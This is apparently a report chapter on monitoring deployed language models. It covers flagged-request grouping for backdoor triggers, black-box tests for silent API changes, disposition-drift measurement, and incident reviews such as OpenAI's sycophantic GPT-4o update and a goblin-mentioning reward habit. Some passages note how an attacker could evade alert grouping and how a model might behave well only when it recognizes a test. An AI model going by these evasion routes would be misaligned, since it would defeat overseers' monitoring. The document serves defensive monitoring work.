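Grouping by user can help even when 12% of harmless requests are flagged. About 370 harmless users would have five or more of their ten requests flagged by chance, but the chance of any one of them having all ten flagged is less than one in a billion. An attacker whose ten requests were all flagged would therefore be obvious.

In practice, false alarms tend to involve the same people. The Google DeepMind results suggest that someone who teaches computer security would trigger alerts all week. The monitor might flag every request from a user who writes in a language missing from the baseline. Comparing users with others who do similar work would remove some of these false alarms, and analysts could mark the rest as known. An attacker who sends one request from each of ten accounts would defeat the grouping of alerts by account.

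In a long session, each new request usually includes the earlier conversation, so a single odd phrase can trigger an alert at every step. The SIEM should group these alerts into one case because they are all the same piece of evidence. Grouping them saves analysts time but doesn't make the case more likely to be real.

Grouping by phrase is the most promising approach for backdoors with a fixed trigger, because it works across accounts. For each phrase, the operator compares the number of flagged requests containing it with the number expected by chance. If the monitor flags 12% of all requests, a phrase that occurs in 5,000 requests should appear in about 600 flagged ones. A phrase that occurs in only ten requests, all of them flagged, is worth investigating. With millions of phrases in a day's traffic, some will still rank high because they are typical of an unusual subject. The operator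 can test the leading candidates the same way as phrases from Microsoft's scanner.

A detector that indicates which words caused an alert would shorten the list of possible triggers. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2026) scores each token by how strongly it draws the model's attention and how much it affects the result, since a trigger tends to dominate both. In tests on text classifiers, the method significantly reduced attack success compared with earlier defenses. The experiments did not cover models that write long answers.

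Document IDs are useful in the same way. If an attacker hides the trigger in one of a company's help pages, the alerts will come from unrelated users who asked different questions, but the logs will show that the system retrieved the same page for all of them.

Grouping flagged requests by phrase requires logs that contain their text and at least a count of how often each phrase occurs in the other requests. This works poorly when the trigger is a writing style, although grouping by subject may help if the trigger is a topic. Grouping also needs several triggered requests to show a pattern, so it is unlikely to catch an attacker who uses the backdoor only once, to approve one payment or copy one password, and leaves a single alert among thousands.

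## Testing from outside whether a model has changed

An API customer can't hash the provider's weights or read the model's internal activity, but it can compare answers to the same prompts, either from the API on two dates or from the API and a trusted copy of the model. The customer wants to know whether the same model, in the same configuration, could have produced both sets of answers.

Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. The tester computes a test statistic, a number that grows as the two sets become less alike, and then the p-value, the probability of getting a value at least that large if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a limit set in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that something changed. *Model Equality Testing*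 (2024) applied this approach to language model APIs, and most of the later work builds on it.

A customer can learn almost nothing about whether a model has changed by comparing single answers. Suppose a model answers yes to a borderline question 70% of the time. Two answers from the unchanged model disagree 42% of the time. If an update lowers the share of yeses to 60%, an old answer and a new one disagree 46% of the time, only slightly more often. With 1,000 answers from each date, the customer would get about 700 yeses before the update and 600 after it, a gap far too large to be chance.

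Many testers get their p-values from a permutation test. They mix the two sets of answers, split them at random into two groups, compute the statistic again, and repeat this many times. If 1% of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1%. The tester doesn't need to know how ordinary variation is distributed, but both sets should come from similar conditions, such as equally busy servers.

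### Log probability tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test for APIs that return logprobs. The tester sends the one-letter prompt "x", requests a single output token, and records the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. It doesn't matter which token the model produces.

Logprobs contain much more information than sampled text. Suppose a token's probability rises from 30% to 31% between two dates. Someone who can only count how often the token appears would need about 33,000 answers from each date to detect this reliably. With logprobs, a few requests can reveal the change, from −1.204 to −1.171, if the normal fluctuation is small enough.

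Because logprobs always fluctuate a little on a busy server, the researchers compare averages. If a₁(v) and a₂(v) are the average logprobs of token v on the two dates, and m tokens appeared in total, the test statistic is

S = (1/m) Σ |a₁(v) − a₂(v)|.

When a token is missing from one response's list, the researchers give it the lowest logprob on that list, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test turns S into a p-value.

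They built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to drastically changed, by fine-tuning it, setting some of its weights to zero or adding random noise. They applied it to five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table compares their method with two alternatives, using ten responses per prompt from each version. The costs assume one test an hour at GPT-4.1 prices.

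| What the test compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts (*Model Equality Testing*) | 0.670 | $146 |

The smallest change the logprob test detected was a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. The uncertainty ranges for the logprob test and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy.

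All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one small Qwen model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker might well use LoRA, but would probably need far more than one step to teach a model anything useful.

The test could detect a backdoor added by fine-tuning after the customer recorded the baseline, even though the prompt "x" is unrelated to any trigger. Fine-tuning changes most of the weights, which tends to change the logprobs after "x". The test may miss a narrower change, such as a ROME edit. TinyChange includes neither backdoors nor edits of this kind, so the AUC above is not a detection rate for attacks.

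Most services don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI companies, where an endpoint is one model offered by one provider. Only 164 of them (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also make the test more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. The test examines only the first token, so it could miss a change that just makes answers shorter.

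### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method for services that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more possible next tokens tie for the highest logit.

Border inputs are sensitive because of the way temperature works. If the two leading tokens have logits that differ by Δ, and all other tokens are negligible, the model picks the leading one with probability

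1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T)).

If two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a slight change to the weights opens a gap of 0.01 between their logits. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token's share rises to only 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. An ordinary prompt, where the top token leads by 1, would not reveal the change at that temperature because the model would pick the same token before and after.

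The researchers prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting almost any small change in the weights grows without limit if the top tokens tie and shrinks to zero if they don't.

Rounding and serving noise make exact ties common, though they ought to be extremely rare. Wu and Xu found that harmless changes in serving software flip answers to nearly tied questions, so the answer to a border input can also change when the weights have not.

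To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The customer then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Each later test takes three answers per input, 15 requests in all, and measures the total variation distance between old and new answers:

TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|,

where p(v) and q(v) are the shares of answers that begin with token v. If a prompt used to give two tokens equally often and now gives only one, TV is 0.5.

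Three answers to a single prompt are too few to show that the model has changed. Even if nothing has changed, a prompt with an exact two-way tie gives the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. If the prompts are independent, the chance that all five do so is about 0.1%, which is why the method averages over several prompts.

B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, a version of *Model Equality Testing* at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC for a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

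Border inputs were easy to find in commercial services. A search of 2,000 candidate prompts per endpoint found at least one for 76% of 131 endpoints. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the model's first token never reached the customer. Border inputs for one model rarely work for another, so a customer may need to find new ones after each model change.

In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that many providers' models behave differently at a temperature of exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it. Some hard-coded behavior at 0 is normal, but he did not expect such a jump, and it remains unexplained. Customers should therefore use exactly the same temperature for the baseline and every later test.

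### Repeated tests and tolerance for small changes

A test with a 5% false-positive rate, run every hour, would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Customers can use a much stricter threshold or wait for a change to persist for several days, but both approaches delay or miss some genuine alarms. They can also accumulate evidence from one test to the next in a way that limits the total risk of a false alarm.

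Statisticians explain this with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the tester checks. The tester raises the alarm at $20. If a change lets the gambler gain 20% per round, the alarm comes after 17 rounds.

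Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this idea to build a test that ignores small changes. The auditor chooses one behavior, such as toxicity, and a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1. Each prompt goes to both the baseline model and the current one, giving scores b and b′. A small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the baseline. After each new prompt, the auditor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

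[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor will accept. A positive ε makes every bet slightly unfavorable, so the gambler profits only if the behavior has shifted by more than ε. The researchers suggest basing ε on a harmless difference. For example, they changed only Llama 3's sampling settings, measured how far its toxicity scores moved, and used the result, 0.0038, as the tolerance.

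They tried the version of the test with no tolerance on three models with 7 billion to 8 billion parameters, after removing the models' safety training to different degrees. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered models almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered ones. The false-positive rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%.

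With a tolerance for small changes, the test suits a company that expects its model to change slightly and wants to know when one behavior changes too much. It detects only changes in the behavior the auditor chose to score. Richter and colleagues also point out that the test isn't designed to detect backdoors.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) also accumulate evidence over time, but they look for any change at all. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes a fingerprint of an endpoint by sending 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. It turns the first token of each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, and compares two fingerprints X and Y, prompt by prompt, with the energy distance:

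2·mean|X − Y| − mean|X − X′| − mean|Y − Y′|.

This is twice the average distance between vectors from different fingerprints, minus the average distances between vectors within each fingerprint. It is about zero when the two fingerprints differ only by chance.

The researchers ran models on their own server and changed one thing at a time. The system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit rounding on the next fingerprint. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 hourly fingerprints, or 14,400 requests. The system raised no false alarms, but the experiments were too short to show that its false-positive rate is low. B3IT sends far fewer requests per test, but Stability Monitor's fixed prompts work on any endpoint and don't need replacing after a change.

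### Comparing an API with a trusted copy

A customer who compares an API's outputs only with its earlier outputs can't tell whether the provider was serving the right model to begin with. If the model has open weights, the customer can run a trusted copy and use its outputs as the baseline.

Auditors who know the provider's random seed can compare answers token by token, as with DiFR. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts once to the API and 100 times to a trusted copy of the model. For each token in every answer, the copy ranks the possible tokens from most to least likely and finds the rank of the one that appears. The answer's score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks.

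For each prompt, the auditor calculates r, the share of the copy's 100 answers that scored lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random. If the API is serving the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the API's answers are unusual for the approved model, too many values of r fall near one end. The auditor sorts the n values and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

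1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²,

where r(i) is the i-th smallest value. The sum measures how far the values are from being evenly spaced.

A dishonest provider could use a substitute model for only some requests. The researchers therefore varied the substitute's share of traffic from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over all the shares. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 when the substitute was the approved model with a hidden system prompt that encouraged harmful answers. For models rounded to 4 bits, the average was 0.39 to 0.64. For 8-bit versions, it was 0.05 to 0.13, not much better than the 0.05 expected by chance.

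The rank test is hard for a cheating provider to recognize because it uses ordinary user questions and asks each one only once. By contrast, a provider could easily recognize the prompt "x" arriving every hour and send it to the original model. However, Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider who knew exactly how it worked.

Honest providers can also fail such a test. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares the API with only one setup of the trusted copy may mistake these choices for a substitute model. A fair comparison has to allow for all the setups an honest provider might use.

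*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, provide the model they claim to. The test uses five simple prompts that ask the model to choose from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so 50 answers to each prompt are usually enough to tell them apart. The paper compares 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in 240 combinations of claimed and actual model. For the four models whose costs were analyzed, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048.

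For closed models, the trusted copy in this test is usually the developer's own API, so the test can't reveal a change the developer made before the auditor recorded the baseline. Miao and colleagues also found that changed settings alone could make the right model fail the test. Their test can't show whether a failure comes from a different model, an added document search or some other change in the service.

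### Changes found in real services

Several of these projects monitored commercial APIs. Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints, sending hourly requests for more than four months, and identified 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. They flagged a change only when the test statistic exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose customers might have expected more stability because the weights are public. They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

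The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Without confirmation, the researchers can't tell how many of the 37 suspected changes were genuine, or whether they were in the models or the hardware.

B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. A public changelog explained one of them. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who missed the announcement would have been using a different model under the old name.

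Leshin and colleagues compared companies that served the same open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, nearly every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint differed enough from the last to count as a change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable. In December, the system raised an alarm about another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. This is evidence that the alarms can reflect real events, although a customer looking for an attacker would have considered this one false.

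Using the rank test, Zhu and colleagues detected a difference between their own copy of a small Llama model and the served versions in 96% of trials for Nebius and 99% for Novita. They also found that a trivial difference can produce a misleading result. A test that compared answers character by character flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

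None of the changes with a known cause was an attack. Chauvin argues that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them. Chauvin also calls on providers to announce every change to models or infrastructure, and to return logprobs where there is no concern about someone copying the model.

### How many prompts it takes to detect a rise in refusals

A deployer often has a more specific question, such as whether the model now refuses more requests. To detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, each sample needs about

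n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent prompts. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

Suppose the refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%. The variance terms are 0.0196 and 0.0291, and the squared difference is 0.0001. The formula gives about 3,800 prompts before the change and the same number after it. With only 200 prompts in each sample, the deployer would expect four refusals before and six after, a difference that often arises by chance. Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many prompts.

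Sending 3,800 prompts of 100 tokens and getting answers of 200 tokens would cost about $10 at the prices used for log probability tracking ($3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens). Doing this hourly would cost about $90,000 a year, compared with $0.14 for the logprob test. But the logprob test only detects that something changed, and it could raise the same alarm if the provider replaced a graphics card or if the model started giving dangerous advice.

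A deployer can sensibly run a logprob or border input test every hour and the larger behavioral test after an alarm. It should also run the behavioral test on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly for about $530 a year, because the cheaper hourly tests can miss changes. The deployer needs to record the behavioral baseline in advance, since the old model may no longer be available after an alarm.

### Measuring drift in a model's dispositions

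Refusals are easy to count, but a deployer may also worry about subtler tendencies, such as whether an agent seeks more access than it needs. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) developed a way to measure these tendencies with known precision. He calls a model's stable tendencies its disposition.

His test has three sets of questions. The first checks whether the model declines resources and powers it doesn't need, the second whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and the third whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets contain 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third contains 35 questions. A second language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

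Kaplan first measured the test's own noise by giving every model the same questions twice. On the questions about resources and powers, the two results differed by more than the expected margin for two of 40 models and settings, which is what chance would produce. He defines the smallest drift the test can reliably detect as 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84, as in the refusal example). This was usually between 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions, and more for the harmful requests. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' own answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would.

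Next he created drift of known strength. He fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers, and varied the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. He compared each fine-tuned model with a version trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning.

An overall score can hide a large change in one behavior. In a preliminary run with seven dimensions, training on entirely harmful advice lowered the combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but it lowered the score for declining unneeded resources by about 18 points. If seven dimensions count equally, an 18-point drop in one lowers the average by less than 3 points, so deployers should examine each behavior separately.

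Qwen can reason before it answers, and doing so hid much of the drift. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in its score for declining resources and powers it doesn't need.

| Share of harmful training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but its share of aligned answers was 30 points lower when reasoning was off. In a separate experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drop in aligned answers at 75% harmful training data from 21 points to 5.

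The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, and misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model did not seem to be planning harm and hiding it in its answers. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mostly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's original safety training.

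These experiments used two small models and deliberate fine-tuning, and did not cover real provider updates or closed models. The questions also looked like tests, so a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could escape detection. Even so, the result means that a deployer may get behavior its tests never measured if it tests a model with reasoning on, then shortens or disables reasoning to save money. It should keep a separate baseline for each reasoning setting that it uses or might switch to.

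## Detecting drift in live traffic and user reports

A test on fixed prompts covers only the behaviors someone chose to test. Users ask about many other things, and some of them notice when the answers get worse. But the operator can't control what users ask and rarely knows what the right answer would have been.

### Signals from real use

| Signal | What a change may reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
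| Refusal rate | A tighter filter or an edited system prompt | Wrong answers that aren't refusals |
| Answer length | A changed instruction or setting | Wrong answers of normal length |
| Tool errors | Badly formed tool calls or a broken connection | A call that succeeds but does the wrong thing |
| User ratings | Answers that users dislike | Users who never rate, and bad answers that people enjoy |
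| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Users who leave without complaining |
| Scores from a judge model | Lower quality by a written standard | Errors that the judge also makes |

None of these directly measures correctness, because live requests don't come with correct answers to compare against. A person who asks for a summary of a contract often hasn't read the contract, so they can't tell if the summary omits a penalty clause. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Some tasks give partial evidence, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a customer returns with the same question. For most others, the operator has to pay experts to check a small random sample.

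A judge model can score far more answers than experts can, but its errors distort the result. Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad answers and 5% of good ones. If 2% of answers are bad, the judge flags 6.5% of all answers, most of them wrongly. If the share of bad answers rises to 2.5%, the flagged share rises only to about 6.9%. An update to the judge could easily cause a larger jump, so operators should keep its version fixed and regularly rescore a set of old answers.

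Attackers can also manipulate these signals. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes tampering with telemetry and with the user feedback channel among the threats that operators should monitor.

### Adding up small changes

Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 2.0% of the answers they rate, and after an update they give it to 2.5%. On any single day, the extra half point could be chance. A cumulative-sum detector (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for factory inspection in 1954, adds up the daily excess:

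S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k).

Here x(t) is the day's rate, μ is the baseline and k is a tolerance for changes too small to matter. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h.

With a baseline of 2.0%, a tolerance of 0.1 point and a threshold of 1.5 points, each day at 2.5% adds 0.4 points to S. Starting from zero, S reaches 1.2 on the third day and 1.6 on the fourth, which triggers the alarm. If the rate returned to 2.0% before then, S would fall by 0.1 point a day. S can't fall below zero, so a month of low rates doesn't offset a later rise.

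With 1,000 rated answers a day, chance alone gives a 2% rate a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points, and this detector would give a false alarm roughly every seven weeks. Raising the threshold to 3.8 points would reduce that to about one every two years, but the detector would then take about ten days to catch the rise. An alarm that considered each day separately would take about three weeks at the same false-alarm rate. With 10,000 ratings a day, the original threshold would almost never give a false alarm by chance. Weekends and product launches also move ratings, so operators should compare each day with similar days.

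An operator that recalculates its baseline every week from recent traffic will gradually accept a slow decline as normal. Keeping an old baseline alongside the recent one makes such a decline visible.

### When the users change

The same alarm could go off even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose 80% of the questions a support assistant receives are about billing and 20% are technical, and users give a thumbs-down to 1.5% of billing answers and 4% of technical ones. The overall thumbs-down rate is 2.0%. If technical questions grow to 40% of the total, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, although the model answers each kind of question as well as before.

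To measure input drift, an operator can sort requests by topic, language or length and compare the shares in each category with the baseline. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)],

where p(i) is the current share of category i and q(i) is its baseline share. D is zero if the shares are identical. In this example it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10.

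Whether 0.10 is large depends on the sample size and how much D normally varies from week to week. Even with no drift, n requests sorted into c categories give an average D of about (c − 1)/(2n), or about 0.02 for 1,000 requests in 50 categories. A category that never appeared in the baseline makes D infinite, so analysts usually add a small count to every category before calculating D.

D is calculated only from requests, so a high value can't show that the model changed. A low value doesn't rule out harder questions, since billing questions could become more complicated while their share stays at 80%. A worse model can also cause input drift, because dissatisfied users rephrase their questions or leave.

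The operator can learn more by comparing ratings within each category. If the thumbs-down rate is still 1.5% for billing and 4% for technical questions, the change in the mix of questions explains the alarm. If both rates have risen, the cause may be the model or another part of the product. The operator can remove the effect of new users by rerunning saved prompts through the whole product.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

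In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems serving the models, whose weights had not changed.

| Fault | Main dates in 2025 | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service sent short requests to servers configured for very long inputs | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
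| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| A compiler bug in the selection of tokens | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and probably some Sonnet 4 traffic | The most likely token sometimes disappeared |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it much worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others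 got none. Anthropic gave no figures for how many people the other two faults affected.

The compiler bug shows how a rounding difference can become a serious fault. Part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could produce different results for which token was most probable. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. On August 26, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could make the bug disappear.

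Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final score barely changes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

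Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. On the incident's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credited detailed community reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

An average over all traffic would probably have missed the routing fault at first. Suppose the wrong server doubled the thumbs-down rate from 2% to 4%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would rise by only 0.016 percentage points, well within the tolerance of the CUSUM above. If 16% of requests had stayed affected, the CUSUM would have raised an alarm on the seventh day. A separate CUSUM for the servers that received misrouted requests could have raised one on the first day, if enough users had rated their answers and the logs had recorded which server produced each one.

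Afterwards, Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly slower. It developed more sensitive evaluations, began to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without compromising privacy. Mike Hearn, a developer quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because comparing the fast method's output with an exact calculation is a more direct check than grading whole answers.

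### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI staff spent two days watching early use of the update, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday they were convinced something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say how many people had received the update, but *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

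The update had passed OpenAI's automated evaluations and done well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' apparent approval over its testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

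User ratings were also part of the cause. The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model can become more harmful while its negative ratings fall. A CUSUM alarm set to detect a rise in thumbs-down ratings would not go off in that case.

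OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that behavioral problems, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch even when the metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI reacted within days, while Anthropic took weeks to find its first fault, largely because Anthropic's problem was harder to diagnose. OpenAI had released one update on a known date and could compare it with the previous version. Anthropic had three faults on several kinds of hardware, and most requests were unaffected.

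### Two cases from 2026

The quality of Anthropic's coding product declined again in March and April 2026. Besides the April change to the system prompt, Anthropic found two earlier causes. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, then reversed this on April 7 after users complained that the product seemed less intelligent. On March 26 it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept losing the record of why it had chosen its actions.

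The bug went undetected through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The instruction to give shorter answers had also passed weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop on one of them.

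Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It says that users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several said they had canceled their subscriptions.

All three changes were in the product built around the model and didn't affect the API, so a customer that tested the API with fixed prompts would have found nothing wrong. Tracking how often the service reused stored work from earlier turns might have helped detect the deletion bug, because each deletion prevented that reuse. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually quickly. A sudden fall in the reuse rate is easier to verify than a complaint that the model seems forgetful.

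Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also plans slower rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, and wants more of its staff to use the public version.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the other case, in which models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often over several releases. After complaints in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with users, OpenAI checked how often ChatGPT used certain words and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since that model's launch. The increase didn't seem alarming, but the habit grew again with GPT-5.4.

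Splitting the traffic by settings revealed the source, a personality option called "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

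The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused some of the model's outputs in later training. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit. For its coding product, OpenAI added an instruction that suppressed mentions of the creatures.

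A model's mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to count. An operator could use the same method to track a more harmful habit, such as recommending one company's products, but someone would first have to think of a word or phrase to count.

### How far to trust complaints

In these cases, user feedback revealed real problems, but complaints can also rise without one large fault behind them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team investigated reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, had become worse. The company's main product metrics showed no decline, and the team found several small causes rather than a single large one.

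To look for patterns, the team trained models to predict whether users would keep using the product, based on details such as their software version and the hardware that handled their requests. The results gave some support to evaluations that had shown slightly worse performance on older machines, and the team removed those machines. The team also found a bug this way that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

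Part of the apparent decline came from changes in how people used Codex. More sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each replacement. Users had also connected more outside tools. This part of the decline combined input drift with a weakness that was already in the product.

The team gave engineers new tools to trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and the engineers used them to sort through more than 100 reports a day. A complaint linked to a trace ID is much more useful to an investigator than a post saying only that the model has become stupid, because it provides a place to start.

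Some complaints never lead to a known cause. In 2024, The Decoder reported that users thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse, but Anthropic found no widespread problem and had not changed the model or the software serving it. The users may have been mistaken, but an investigation that finds nothing isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's tests failed to detect real faults a year later. Operators can reasonably treat a sudden rise in complaints as a reason to run more tests, especially if the complaints come from one product version or group of servers.

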